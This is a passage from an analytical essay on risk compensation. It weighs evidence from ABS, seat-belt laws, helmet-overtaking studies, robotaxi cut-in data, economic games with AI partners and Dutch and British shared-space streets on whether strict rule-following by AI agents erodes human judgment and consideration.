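The cabs with and without ABS crashed about equally often, although in different ways, and in some accounts the ABS cabs crashed slightly more. The researchers identified six ways in which drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer. This is probably the best evidence for risk homeostasis. But an analysis of German crashes had predicted that fitting ABS to every car would prevent only 10 to 15 per cent of severe ones. If the benefit in Munich was roughly that size, drivers needed to increase their risk by only 11 to 18 per cent to cancel it out. Drivers who adjust slightly to any change in safety, without aiming for a particular level of risk, would have produced the same result.

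ABS may also have helped less than its designers expected. TRL, a British transport research organisation, found more accidents among women and older men who drove cars with ABS. It suggested that something about the system kept many drivers from benefiting, even those who understood it. If so, *r* was smaller for those drivers to begin with. We can't tell from crash rates alone whether a device failed or whether it worked but made people careless.

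Seat belts allow a cleaner test because a belt protects only the person wearing it. For a pedestrian *r* is zero, so the formula reduces to 1 + *k*, and any extra recklessness among belted drivers should show up in full as extra deaths outside the car. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) applied this test to the 50 American states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. All except New Hampshire introduced a belt law in those years, at different dates.

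Cohen and Einav found that a 10 per cent rise in belt use cut occupant deaths by about 1.3 per cent and had no significant effect on deaths outside the car. They used only the changes in belt use that seat-belt laws produced, because people also buckle up when their roads are dangerous. Without that restriction, the data looked like support for Peltzman, since deaths both inside and outside cars were higher where more people wore belts. A law raised belt use by about 11 percentage points if the police could fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for something else, and by about 22 if they could stop it for the belt alone.

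That does not rule out a small effect. Within their margin of error, the same rise in belt use could have increased deaths outside the car by as much as 2 per cent. About 35,000 occupants and 5,000 other people died each year, so even at that extreme, about 100 added deaths outside cars would have offset only part of the 465 or so lives saved inside them.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced these results and extended the data to 2019. They found that the stricter kind of law cut occupant deaths by 5 to 9 per cent, and their main estimates again show no effect on people outside the car. A few of their alternative calculations do suggest compensation. When they gave populous states more weight, three of four versions showed more deaths outside cars after a state moved from weaker to stronger enforcement.

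Researchers in Canada observed driving directly, which shows how people drive better than counting deaths does. Newfoundland began to enforce a seat belt law, which raised belt use from 16 to 77 per cent, while Nova Scotia had no such law. Observers in both provinces recorded speed, following distance, whether drivers stopped for an amber light, and how they turned left in front of oncoming traffic. Driving changed by similar amounts in the two provinces, except that Newfoundlanders slowed down on expressways. The researchers found no risk compensation. A test of whether rule-following by AI agents erodes human judgment needs this kind of comparison.

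### The helmet and the driver behind

Drivers who speed because they are wearing a seat belt are responding to their own protection, whereas people around an AI agent would mostly be responding to how safe or predictable the agent looks. Research on bicycle helmets covers both kinds of response.

Helmets do not seem to make cyclists take more risks. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviews 23 studies, of which 18 did not support risk compensation, two supported it and three had mixed results. Ten linked helmets with safer cycling, though this may only mean that careful people buy helmets. In one experiment, cyclists who usually wore a helmet rode more slowly without it, while those who usually didn't wear one rode at the same speed either way. If helmets encouraged risk-taking, the second group should have ridden faster with a helmet on.

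*Drivers overtaking bicyclists* (Walker, 2007) reported an experiment on how drivers behave around a cyclist. Ian Walker, a psychologist at the University of Bath, rode 320 kilometres around Salisbury and Bristol with an ultrasonic distance sensor hidden on the bicycle. Every few kilometres he changed how far he rode from the edge of the road and whether he wore a helmet. The sensor measured 2,355 overtakes.

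Drivers overtaking Walker on his bicycle came closer when he wore a helmet, by 8.5 centimetres on the raw averages. He also compared the closest quarter of the passes with the widest quarter, and wearing the helmet multiplied the odds of a pass being in the closest quarter by 1.41. Riding a metre further from the edge of the road multiplied those odds by about seven, because drivers tended to take much the same path wherever he was. On one stretch of road he sometimes wore a long wig so that he looked like a woman from behind, and drivers then left over 14 centimetres more room. A bus and a lorry each hit him during the study while he was wearing the helmet, but two collisions are too few to show whether the helmet affected his risk of being hit.

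Walker offered two explanations for the helmet effect. Drivers may think that a crash would do less harm to a cyclist in a helmet, and so accept a higher chance of crashing. This is an unusual form of risk compensation, because the driver is risking someone else's safety. Alternatively, drivers may take the helmet as a sign of an experienced rider who will not swerve. An earlier survey found that many drivers do consider helmeted cyclists more sensible and predictable. Walker distrusted both beliefs, pointing out that experienced riders also meet potholes and careless pedestrians.

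The explanation about swerving is more relevant here. If drivers leave less room for a cyclist who looks predictable, they might also leave less room for a robotaxi, because people may expect a strict rule-follower never to do anything surprising.

Olivier and Walter (2013), in *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing*, reanalysed Walker's data. They counted a pass as close if it was under one metre, a distance that many safety campaigns and some laws use. By that definition, 5.2 per cent of passes were close with the helmet and 4.1 per cent without. After adjusting for vehicle size, city and distance from the kerb, they estimated an odds ratio of 1.13 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.68) and concluded that helmets were not associated with close passing.

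They confirmed that drivers came closer on average when Walker wore a helmet, but their adjustments reduced the difference from 8.5 to 5.8 centimetres. Walker was bareheaded for 426 of the 670 passes at the position nearest the kerb, where drivers leave the most room, so his road position accounted for part of the raw difference.

| Distance left by the driver | Helmet (1,149 passes) | No helmet (1,206 passes) |
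|---|---|---|
| Under 0.75 m | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 0.75 to 1 m | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| 1 to 1.5 m | 45.6% | 38.9% |
| 1.5 to 2 m | 39.6% | 42.1% |
| 2 m or more | 9.6% | 14.9% |

These percentages are not adjusted for road position, but they suggest that the helmet mainly turned generous passes into ordinary ones. (Both sides had the helmet labels backwards at some point, Walker in his published counts and Olivier and Walter in two graphs, which they fixed in a *Correction* (2014).)

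Much of the dispute is about whether this matters to a cyclist. Randy Swart of the Bicycle Helmet Safety Institute told Scientific American's *Strange but True* that drivers were already giving Walker plenty of room, so a few centimetres were insignificant. Swart joked that a cyclist who really wanted space should wobble down the road, advice that follows directly from Walker's idea about predictability.

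Olivier and Walter are right that losing six centimetres out of two metres is unlikely to hurt anyone. But 109 close passes are too few to support their stronger conclusion that there is no association with close passing, because their confidence interval includes the 1.41 that Walker reported for his own definition. They also argued that Walker's sample was so large that it risked producing a false positive, but a larger sample does not raise that risk at a fixed significance level. It lets researchers detect smaller real effects, and they then have to judge whether those effects are big enough to matter.

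Walker and Robinson (2019) replied in *Bicycle helmet wearing is associated with closer overtaking by drivers* that Olivier and Walter had discarded most of the information by sorting passes into close and not close, and that a slightly different cut-off would reverse the conclusion. Olivier and Walter's own checks partly support the second point, because the helmet effect is statistically significant at cut-offs of 1.5 and 2 metres. Walker and Robinson estimated that drivers passed 0.23 standard deviations closer overall when the rider wore a helmet. They thought this could matter if whatever produces more near misses also produces more collisions, an assumption that neither analysis tests.

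So drivers probably did treat a helmeted Walker slightly differently. But he was the only rider, and he knew when he was wearing the helmet. He may have ridden a little differently with it on, in ways the sensor did not record.

A follow-up experiment weakens the explanation about predictability. Walker, Garrard and Jowitt, in *The influence of a bicycle commuter's appearance on drivers’ overtaking proximities*, tested clothing that signalled different levels of skill, from a sport rider's outfit to a vest printed with "novice cyclist". According to IrishCycle's *High-vis on cyclists unlikely to stop dangerous overtaking* (2013), Garrard commuted in London for several months on the same bicycle, choosing among seven outfits at random. If drivers give more room to riders who might swerve, they should have given more to the rider in the novice vest, but they didn't. The only outfit that made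 a substantial difference was a vest that mentioned the police and suggested that the rider was filming, so drivers may care more about risks to themselves.

*Influences on lateral passing distance when motor vehicles overtake bicycles* (2020), a review of 36 studies, is consistent with this. Drivers left more room on wider roads and on roads with higher speed limits, while studies of the cyclist's gender or type gave mixed results. The review favours a model in which drivers mainly protect their own comfort zone, and so pass closer to the cyclist when another car is coming. A road user's appearance may have some effect, but a small one compared with the width of the road.

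### What carries over to AI agents

Risk compensation applies to an AI agent only if the agent makes people feel safer, and strict rule-following often doesn't have that effect. A robotaxi that reliably keeps to the speed limit might make people feel safer, but a shopping agent that refuses to take back a torn shirt does not. If its customers start photographing every parcel as they open it, they are protecting themselves against a refused return, which is not risk compensation.

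Offices have their own version of this effect. A clerk who knows that an AI agent checks every claim form may read the forms less carefully, as some Munich drivers paid less attention once they had ABS. If the clerk lets 20 per cent more errors through and the agent catches half of all the errors that reach it, the insurer still ends up with 40 per cent fewer errors than before. But the clerk's response may not be the same size as a driver's. The clerk has less reason to stay careful, since a driver who misjudges a gap may be hurt, while a clerk who misses a wrong date may never hear about it.

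The road studies provide little evidence about the later premises because the researchers did not measure spillover or loss of skill. Walker recorded how drivers treated one cyclist at one moment. He did not check whether a driver who passed him closely then gave less room to the next cyclist without a helmet, which would have been spillover. Similarly, a taxi driver who brakes late because the cab has ABS may still know how to brake early. To find out whether that skill had declined, the researchers would have had to observe the driver in a cab without ABS.

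The seat-belt data include something closer to such a test, because Massachusetts, Nebraska, North Dakota and Oregon each passed a belt law, repealed it and later reinstated it. Cohen and Einav report that belt use dropped sharply on repeal and rose again as soon as the law returned. People were mostly responding to the law in force and had not formed a habit that outlasted it. However, the original laws had lasted no more than two years, which gave a habit little time to form. A belt also works whatever other drivers expect, while a driver who wants to revive the Pittsburgh left needs the oncoming driver to remember it too.

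## How people drive and walk around self-driving cars

A self-driving car can change how much danger everyone near it expects, whereas a seat belt changes how much danger its wearer is in. The most direct test of the second premise is therefore to watch the people near the car. Researchers have mostly watched drivers pull out in front of self-driving cars, cut in on them and follow them. Others have run games in which people play against an AI agent for money. The best-known prediction, however, is about pedestrians.

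### When it pays to step out

On most streets, pedestrians wait for cars even where the law gives pedestrians priority. Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, explains this as a game of chicken. Stepping out saves time, but the driver may be drunk or distracted and fail to stop. Stepping out makes sense only when the time saved is worth more than the expected harm, which is the probability that the car doesn't yield multiplied by the harm it would do.

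Suppose, using invented numbers, that the time a pedestrian saves by stepping out is worth 1, the harm of being hit is 1,000, and 4 in 1,000 human drivers fail to yield. Stepping out then carries an average harm of 4 for a gain of 1, so the pedestrian waits. Stepping out becomes worthwhile once the chance of a car not yielding falls below 1 in 1,000.

If self-driving cars that always yield make up a share *s* of the traffic and look like other cars, the chance that the next car fails to yield is 0.004(1 − *s*), which drops below 0.001 when *s* passes 75 per cent. If pedestrians can recognise the self-driving cars, it is worth stepping out in front of even the first one on the road, and they can still wait for other cars. Millard-Ball listed this ability among the model's assumptions, according to The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell*.

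The threshold depends on how reliable human drivers are. If 2 in 1,000 fail to yield, the threshold falls to 50 per cent, and if 10 in 1,000 fail, it rises to 90 per cent. Above the threshold, pedestrians who cannot tell the cars apart also step out in front of human drivers, who are no more likely to stop than before. When 80 per cent of cars are self-driving, a pedestrian still risks an average loss of 0.8 to gain 1, all of it from the remaining human drivers. People would treat each other differently even though their attitudes and habits had not changed.

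Pedestrians have the advantage in this model mainly because the cars are cautious. At a marked crossing, a cautious car and a strictly rule-following car would both stop, since the law requires it. In the middle of a block, a car programmed to take its right of way would not yield to a pedestrian, but one designed above all to avoid hitting people would, if it had room to brake. According to a Scientific American article about the model, people would step out even there, and local customs would become irrelevant.

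UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes Millard-Ball as writing that, for a passenger, this "would be like driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children", and describes two possible responses. Cities could turn more streets over to pedestrians, or they could remove crossings, put up fences and fine more jaywalkers. Fences and fines would replace an informal negotiation between walkers and drivers with a stricter rule for everybody. The custom of negotiating could then disappear even if nobody carried habits from robotaxis over to their dealings with other people.

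Real road users may not calculate as the model assumes. Kalantari (2023), in *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings*, found that drivers and pedestrians do not behave as predicted by a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. The model probably predicts the direction of a change better than its size, and Waymo's more assertive cars are already less like the ones it describes.

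### Pulling out in front of a fake

Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, tested whether drivers want less room in front of a car that they think is driving itself. In July 2020, 18 men drove their own cars up and down a straight road near Rozenburg in the Netherlands, where they repeatedly met the same Toyota Prius. On some runs, the Prius had a fake laser sensor on its roof and a "Self-driving" sticker on its side, and its driver held the wheel low, where his hands were harder to see. The same professional driver drove the Prius on every run and kept to the same speeds in both conditions.

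At the start of each run, the participant sat in a parked car while the Prius approached at 40 km/h, and put a hand down at the last moment they thought they could safely pull out. The critical gap is the time the Prius still needed to arrive at that moment. For safety, nobody pulled out.

The critical gaps were smaller in front of the supposed self-driving car (Wilcoxon signed-rank test, *Z* = −3.42, *p* = 0.001). With 18 drivers, the most extreme *Z* possible is about −3.7, so nearly all of them must have shifted toward smaller gaps.

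Before the last three runs with the fake self-driving car, the researchers gave each driver one of two written notes about it, except for one driver who got none because of a technical problem. One note said the car avoided risks and predicted other road users accurately. The other warned that the car could not always detect its surroundings, which sometimes led to unsafe situations. The table gives the average critical gap in front of the fake.

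| | Before the note | After the note |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring note (9 drivers) | 8.82 s | 7.59 s |
| Warning note (8 drivers) | 6.72 s | 6.54 s |

The reassured drivers left 1.2 seconds less, about 14 metres at that speed. Soni and colleagues compared the runs just before and just after the note and found a significant drop for these drivers (*p* = 0.042) but not for those who read the warning (*p* = 0.31). But the two groups already differed by two seconds before reading anything, so an estimate from eight or nine drivers is rough.

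Drivers who had read the reassuring note also left less room when overtaking, pulling back in 1.3 seconds ahead of the fake self-driving car, compared with 1.7 seconds when drivers had no information. When they followed the car, however, half left more room behind the fake than behind the ordinary Prius and half left less. Soni and colleagues' explanation is that a driver in front of the car relies on it to keep a safe distance, while a driver behind it controls the distance.

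The Prius drove the same way throughout, so the participants were responding to a label, not to anything they had learned from the car's behaviour. They also reported trusting the fake self-driving car no more than the ordinary one. Some said they felt safe because a person inside could take over, which may be why the warning had so little effect. The researchers had shown them pictures of both versions beforehand, so some may have guessed the experiment's purpose.

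In a larger simulator experiment at Delft, with 114 participants, the self-driving cars did drive differently. Half the traffic was automated, with a defensive version that stayed 3.5 seconds behind the car ahead and a bolder one that stayed 1.5 seconds behind (Reddy, Raju and colleagues, 2025, *Incorporating Behavioral Adaptation of Human Drivers in Predicting Traffic Efficiency*). Participants had to join this traffic from a side road. Reddy (2025), in *Human Driving Behavior when Interacting with Automated Vehicles*, reports that those who could recognise the self-driving cars accepted smaller gaps when the cars were defensive and larger ones when they were bold. When the cars were unrecognisable, the pattern reversed. Reddy thinks drivers imitate the traffic around them when they don't know it is automated, and otherwise go by how much they trust the technology.

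If that holds on real roads, a company that makes its robotaxis drive more boldly will earn them more respect, as long as people know the cars are self-driving. If the cars have no visible sensors, their bolder driving might lead everyone nearby to drive closer to other cars.

### Cutting in on a robotaxi

Waymo publishes recordings of its cars in ordinary traffic, which show how people drive when they aren't taking part in a study. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) searched 25,906 of these recordings, each about nine seconds long, for moments when a human driver moved into the lane just ahead of another vehicle.

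| | In front of the robotaxi | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Gap of 5 to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| Gap of 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |

The two-metre difference between the median gaps is far too large to be chance, but the two sets of gaps overlap heavily. If you picked one cut-in in front of a robotaxi and one in front of a human driver at random, the robotaxi cut-in would be tighter about 57 per cent of the time. The tightest cut-ins, under five metres, were more common in front of human drivers.

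Speed is a confound because cut-ins in front of the robotaxi happened mostly at highway speeds, while those in front of human-driven cars included a lot of slower city driving. When Alhuraish and colleagues looked only at cases where the car behind was doing 40 to 65 km/h, the medians were still 7.51 and 9.25 metres. The roads could still differ, since a car may be doing 50 km/h on a clear city street or a crowded motorway. The researchers also kept only recordings in which the robotaxi was moving steadily, but did not apply that condition to the human-driven cars up to 75 metres away.

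Drivers who cut in front of a robotaxi were typically going 6.9 km/h faster than it was, compared with 3.8 km/h faster for those who cut in front of a human-driven car. Alhuraish and colleagues took this speed as a sign of exploitation, inferring that the drivers expected the robotaxi to make way. But a faster car that has already moved in front is pulling away. At those speeds, the two-metre difference between the gaps would disappear in a little over two seconds. A driver who leaves a short gap but pulls away quickly may be taking no more risk than one who leaves a longer gap and stays there.

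The robotaxi's following distance could also produce much of the pattern. The robotaxi leaves more room ahead than most people do, so a faster driver who has just passed it can move over early without having to brake for the next car. When two human drivers travel close together, some cut-ins between them can only be very tight. This would explain both the shorter typical gap in front of the robotaxi and the shortage of gaps under five metres, even if drivers regarded the two kinds of car in the same way. Alhuraish and colleagues accept that observational data can't easily separate the effect of following distance from drivers' intentions.

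The totals also don't show how often people cut in on robotaxis, because each recording has one robotaxi and may have many human-driven cars. If the robotaxi averaged more than about four and a half suitable cars nearby, drivers cut in on it more often than on any one of the others.

Some of the measurements also look wrong. The smallest distance during a lane change cannot be larger than the distance at any one moment, but the median smallest distance in front of the robotaxi is 12.10 metres, compared with 7.58 metres at the moment of entry. Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025) used the same collection of recordings in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*. They warned that it contains inaccuracies and offered their own results mainly as a demonstration of a method.

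Those results are limited evidence against erosion. Chung and colleagues classified 7,636 lane changes as cooperative or uncooperative, and the robotaxis were more often cooperative. They then estimated payoffs from the recordings and simulated repeated encounters. In the simulations, cooperation rose over time regardless of the share of robotaxis. However, the simulated drivers only follow those payoffs, so they cannot come to resent a robotaxi or pick up a bad habit from one.

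One passenger interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (Deng, 2026) described other drivers taking advantage of a robotaxi's hesitation by cutting in, so that it couldn't move forward at all. Another listed unspoken conventions that robotaxis don't follow, such as flashing the headlights to say thank you. A driver who lets a robotaxi in gets no thanks, which might make them less likely to do it again, though nobody seems to have tested this.

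### Following a self-driving car

The field tests of drivers behind an automated car are very small. In a test by Rahmati and colleagues, summarised by Soni and colleagues, nine Americans followed an automated car more closely and smoothly than a human-driven one. The two cars looked identical, so the drivers must have been reacting to how the car moved. Zhao and colleagues tested ten drivers in China and grouped them by their attitude to the technology. Those who believed in it kept a shorter gap behind the automated car than behind the human-driven one, sceptics kept a longer gap, and neutral drivers treated both cars alike. These differences appeared only when the drivers could see that the car was automated.

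Waymo's recordings contain far more drivers, but analyses of them differ even on the direction of the effect. Reddy and colleagues describe one analysis that found shorter time gaps behind robotaxis and another that found longer ones. A third measured queues at traffic lights, where drivers stopped 1.73 metres behind a robotaxi and 2.77 metres behind a human-driven car. Such inconsistent results from the same recordings suggest that the findings depend a good deal on which moments the analysts choose to count.

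How closely people follow other cars in automated traffic also depends on the situation. Aramrattana, Fu and Selpi (2022), in *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles*, put 18 people in a simulator and told them that red cars were automated and black ones were not. When the drivers joined a motorway from a slip road, their average time gap was 2.3 seconds among black cars and 1.3 among red ones. When they started on the motorway itself, it was 3.0 seconds among black cars and 3.5 among red ones. In both situations, some drivers moved closer and others dropped back.

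Stange and colleagues' simulator study, which Reddy and colleagues also review, comes closer to testing strictness because its automated cars kept nearer to the speed limit than the human-driven ones did. Raising the share of automated cars made participants drive more slowly on average and obey the limit more, but it also made them more likely to tailgate, coming within a second of an automated car ahead in more of their encounters with one. Some of the slowing must have come from being stuck behind slower cars, which is a kind of adaptation but doesn't require learning.

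Closer following should lead to more rear-end crashes into robotaxis, but so could unexpected braking by the robotaxis, so a count of these crashes would not show that drivers had changed. If a driver follows 1.5 seconds behind and needs one second to react to brake lights, the margin is half a second. Moving up to 1.2 seconds cuts it to 0.2 seconds. The margin also falls to 0.2 seconds if the driver stays 1.5 seconds behind but the robotaxi brakes where nobody expects it and the surprise lengthens the reaction to 1.3 seconds. Only the driver who moved up has adapted to the robotaxi, but a crash report may look the same in both cases. Investigators would need the following distance just before each crash, which the robotaxi's own sensors could supply.

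### Taking advantage of an AI partner

Road data show very little about people's motives, but games make them easier to study. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) asked whether people cooperate less with AI agents because they expect less cooperation from them or because they are more willing to take advantage of them. Just under 2,000 people took part in nine online experiments. Each participant played one game once, for small sums of money, with either another person or an AI agent that cooperated as often as people do.

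In the Trust game, the second player either gives both players 70 points or takes 100 and leaves the first player with nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if they both cooperated. In Chicken, each player gets 70 if both give way, and neither gets anything if neither does. If only one gives way, that player gets 20 and the other gets 100. Taking turns would average 60 each, so in this version both do better by always giving way. In the Stag Hunt, a player who defects against a cooperative partner earns more than the partner but less than they would have earned by cooperating.

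| | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected an AI agent to cooperate | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

People trusted the AI agents about as much as they trusted each other, with no statistically significant differences in expectations, but they took advantage of the agents more. In the Stag Hunt, most still cooperated when defecting would have cost them money, which suggests that they weren't simply trying to beat a machine.

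In another game by Karpus and colleagues, one player could return a favour that the other had taken a risk to do. Of the players who got that far, 43 per cent returned the favour when the other player was a person and 22 per cent when it was an AI agent. Those who kept the money felt much less guilty if they had kept it from an AI agent. In traffic, guilt and fear of other drivers' anger may be enough to keep people cooperating, but Karpus and colleagues note that a self-driving car cannot give people an angry look.

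The result was less robust in Chicken, the game most like a road junction. In repeat experiments, Karpus and colleagues told some players that the AI agent earned money for an institution and told others nothing about how it reasoned. Players still exploited the agent in the Trust game, but the effect in Chicken shrank. The researchers think this was partly because people had become more averse to risk during the pandemic.

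The effect also varies between countries. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan. As second players in the Trust game, 66 per cent cooperated with a person and 56 per cent with an AI agent, a difference small enough to be chance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rates were almost the same. The Japanese players who exploited an AI agent felt about as bad as those who exploited a person. The paper describes exploitation of machines as absent in Japan. That is a little too strong given the ten-point gap in the Trust game, but the effect was clearly smaller than in the United States. An earlier experiment by de Melo and Terada (2019), *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, fits this pattern less well. It found that people in both Japan and the United States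 cooperated less with machines than with people, though the gap was smaller when the machine's virtual face matched their own ethnicity.

In Spain, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the machine*, found no difference in how much people cooperated with an artificial agent and with a person when they played the Prisoner's Dilemma once. When the same two players met repeatedly, people cooperated less with the agent, even though it was acting on behalf of a person. This matters outside traffic because a customer may deal with a company's AI agent many times, and a person ultimately bears the losses.

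None of these AI agents was following a written rule, so the games show how people treat machines in general. A rigid claims agent would also be harder to exploit than the partners in the Trust game, because it doesn't do favours and customers can take advantage of it only where its rules allow it.

### Better brakes or less consideration

Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations for the shorter gaps in front of robotaxis. Drivers may be exploiting a car that will not respond aggressively, or they may have correctly judged that it brakes more dependably. A short calculation shows why researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations using camera footage alone.

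Suppose a driver gains 1 by cutting in. Doing so carries a 0.0006 chance of a crash in which the driver would lose 1,000, an average loss of 0.6. It also forces the other driver to brake, a loss of 2 for that person. A driver who gives other people's losses 30 per cent of the weight of their own counts this as another 0.6. The total is 1.2, so the driver does not cut in. If the other car is a robotaxi that halves the chance of a crash, the total falls to 0.9 and cutting in is worthwhile. The total also falls, to 0.8, if the chance of a crash stays the same but the driver gives the robotaxi's losses a weight of only 10 per cent.

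In the American games, players expected the same from both partners but still treated them differently, which isolates the second change. The reassuring note in the Dutch test most likely worked through the first change, by making the car seem safer. That belief was mistaken, because the same man was driving. On the road both changes can happen at once, and the delay often affects a passenger in the robotaxi.

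If robotaxis really do brake better, drivers who come to expect this are adapting sensibly and doing little harm. The expectation also gives them no reason to treat human drivers differently, unless they can't tell which cars are which. Giving less weight to how their driving affects others seems more likely to become a habit, but that is a guess. Karpus and colleagues raise a related worry that if AI agents pass as human, people who are unsure whether they are dealing with a person may start to exploit people as well.

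None of these studies followed people from an encounter with a machine to a later one with another person. Each player in the American and Japanese games met either a person or an AI agent, never both. Waymo's recordings end after a few seconds, and nobody can trace a driver from one recording to the next. The Dutch drivers met both versions of the Prius in random order and kept giving more room to the ordinary one, which suggests that they could treat the two differently for an afternoon. With only three scored runs in front of the ordinary car, the test could hardly show whether meeting the fake self-driving car had changed how drivers treated the ordinary one.

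An older British simulator experiment by Gouy and colleagues, which Aramrattana and colleagues describe, comes nearest to showing spillover. Participants followed a car while a line of automated vehicles drove in the next lane. They followed it more closely when the automated vehicles were 0.3 seconds apart than when they were 1.4 seconds apart. The spacing between the automated vehicles therefore affected how closely people followed a different vehicle, but the automated vehicles were still alongside, and the drivers may have gone back to their usual distance as soon as the next lane was empty.

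## Shared-space streets: what happens when formal rules are removed

For decades, some European traffic engineers have used an approach called shared space, which removes most of the signs, signals, kerbs and road markings that keep drivers apart from everybody else. This is the opposite of adding a robotaxi, which follows the rules strictly. If strict rules suppress judgment, people on shared-space streets should start using their judgment again.

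### How shared space is meant to work

The Dutch traffic engineer Hans Monderman (1945–2008) developed shared space in the province of Friesland, out of a worry much like the one about AI agents. "We're losing our capacity for socially responsible behaviour," he told Der Spiegel. He thought that the more instructions people have to follow, the less responsible they feel for what happens.

Engineers remove the traffic lights and priority signs, and often the kerbs as well. Drivers can no longer tell who has priority, so they slow down and look around. This is meant to work through risk compensation, with people taking more care because they feel less safe. Once everyone is moving slowly, a driver and a pedestrian can read each other's faces and movements, and one of them lets the other go. Shared Space's *Final Evaluation and Results* (2008), the report of a European project that Monderman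 led, puts the critical speed at about 30 km/h, on the grounds that gestures and eye contact work only at speeds below the fastest a person can run.

Eye contact may matter less than this account suggests. *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space* (Wang, Worrall, Hespanhol and colleagues, 2024) cites many studies in which drivers and pedestrians communicated mainly through how they moved. When a car slows early, a pedestrian doesn't need eye contact with the driver.

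*Shared space* (Moody and Melia) reports that Monderman originally had the modest aims of reducing accidents and congestion, and that the Dutch towns where he worked also had separate routes that kept cyclists and walkers away from most traffic. British advocates dropped the separate routes and added hopes for better health, more walking and livelier streets. Monderman never published the results of his Friesland schemes, according to *Potential application of Shared Space principles in urban road design* (Edquist and Corben, 2012), so the evidence comes from other people's evaluations.

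### Three Dutch streets

The most famous scheme is the Laweiplein, a square in the town of Drachten. Engineers replaced its traffic lights in about 2001 with a roundabout, fountains and informal crossings where drivers may stop for pedestrians as a courtesy. Traffic in the busiest hour grew from 1,407 vehicles in 2000 to 1,854 in 2005, and the square came to carry about 22,000 a day. But the average delay fell from 53 seconds per vehicle to between 26 and 35, according to the Shared Space project.

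Gerlach, Boenke and colleagues (2008), in *Sinn und Unsinn von Shared Space* ("Sense and nonsense in shared space"), compiled accident records for two junctions in Drachten, the Laweiplein and De Drift, and for the main street of Haren, near Groningen. Their table leaves out the year of rebuilding at each site.

| | Accidents a year before | Accidents a year after | Injury accidents before | Injury accidents after |
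|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laweiplein | 10.3 | 3.4 | 8 in 4 years | 2 in 5 years |
| De Drift | 5.0 | 4.6 | 1 in 4 years | 9 in 8 years |
| Haren | 13.3 | 5.7 | 10 in 6 years | 0 in 3 years |

The Laweiplein is not good evidence that negotiation can replace formal rules, because drivers exchanged one clear rule for another when a roundabout replaced the traffic lights. Gerlach and colleagues describe it as a classic roundabout whose lanes are separate from the areas for walking and cycling. A sign on the central island gives priority to vehicles already going round. The engineers chose this layout because a junction where everyone yields to the right would have caused unacceptable waits. Roundabouts also generally prevent serious crashes because they force everyone to slow down.

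People in Drachten did not feel the improvement. The share who called the Laweiplein unsafe rose from 30 to 45 per cent, and the share who thought traffic flowed badly rose from 5 to 66 per cent, even though delays had fallen. Shared space is supposed to work partly by making people feel unsafe, so the rise in that feeling might count as a kind of success, but the change in opinion about traffic flow is harder to explain.

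In Haren the designers also removed parked cars, and Gerlach and colleagues suspect that the clearer view explains at least part of the drop in accidents. None of the three comparisons includes a similar street that stayed as it was.

De Drift is a better test because the engineers took away the priority signs without building a roundabout. At a junction without signs, Dutch drivers must yield to traffic from the right. About 15,000 motor vehicles and 7,000 bicycles use the junction each day. Gerlach and colleagues found that years after the signs had gone, drivers going straight on still took the priority the signs had given them, and others still granted it. Largely for this reason, the junction coped with about 1,500 vehicles an hour, although the German capacity manual allows for only 600 to 800 at a junction of this type. Cyclists coming from the side had trouble judging when a driver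 would insist on going first, and they were involved in most of the injury accidents.

Drivers at De Drift had turned a written rule into an informal convention, and they kept following it even though it conflicted with the written rule that now applied. David Lewis's account of convention would predict this, since each driver expected the others to follow the old order. But this is hard to describe as a return of judgment, because most drivers seem to have kept doing what they had always done.

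### Ashford and Exhibition Road

Elwick Square in Ashford, Kent, comes closer to what Monderman described. It opened in 2008 on part of a former one-way ring road, with a level granite surface, hardly any markings and a 20 mph limit. About 11,000 vehicles a day cross it. Moody and Melia filmed the square in early 2011 and interviewed 144 pedestrians there.

When a pedestrian's path crossed a vehicle's, the pedestrian gave way at first in 72 per cent of cases. The driver then gave way too in 20 per cent of all cases, and in the other 52 per cent the pedestrian waited until the traffic had passed. If drivers gave way at once in the remaining 28 per cent, they let the pedestrian through in nearly half of all encounters without a sign requiring it. That is a good deal of negotiation, but on unequal terms, because the pedestrian is the one at risk of being run over. Pedestrians treated the informal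 crossings much like zebra crossings, but drivers gave way at once at them in only 37 per cent of cases.

Many people avoided negotiating. More than half of those crossing went round the edge of the square, and 17 per cent of crossings involved running. Of the interviewees who remembered the old layout, 80 per cent had felt safer in it. Among women, 91 per cent were anxious about sharing the space, compared with 58 per cent of men. Regular use had not made people more satisfied with the square, as daily users were more likely to want changes than people who came less than once a week.

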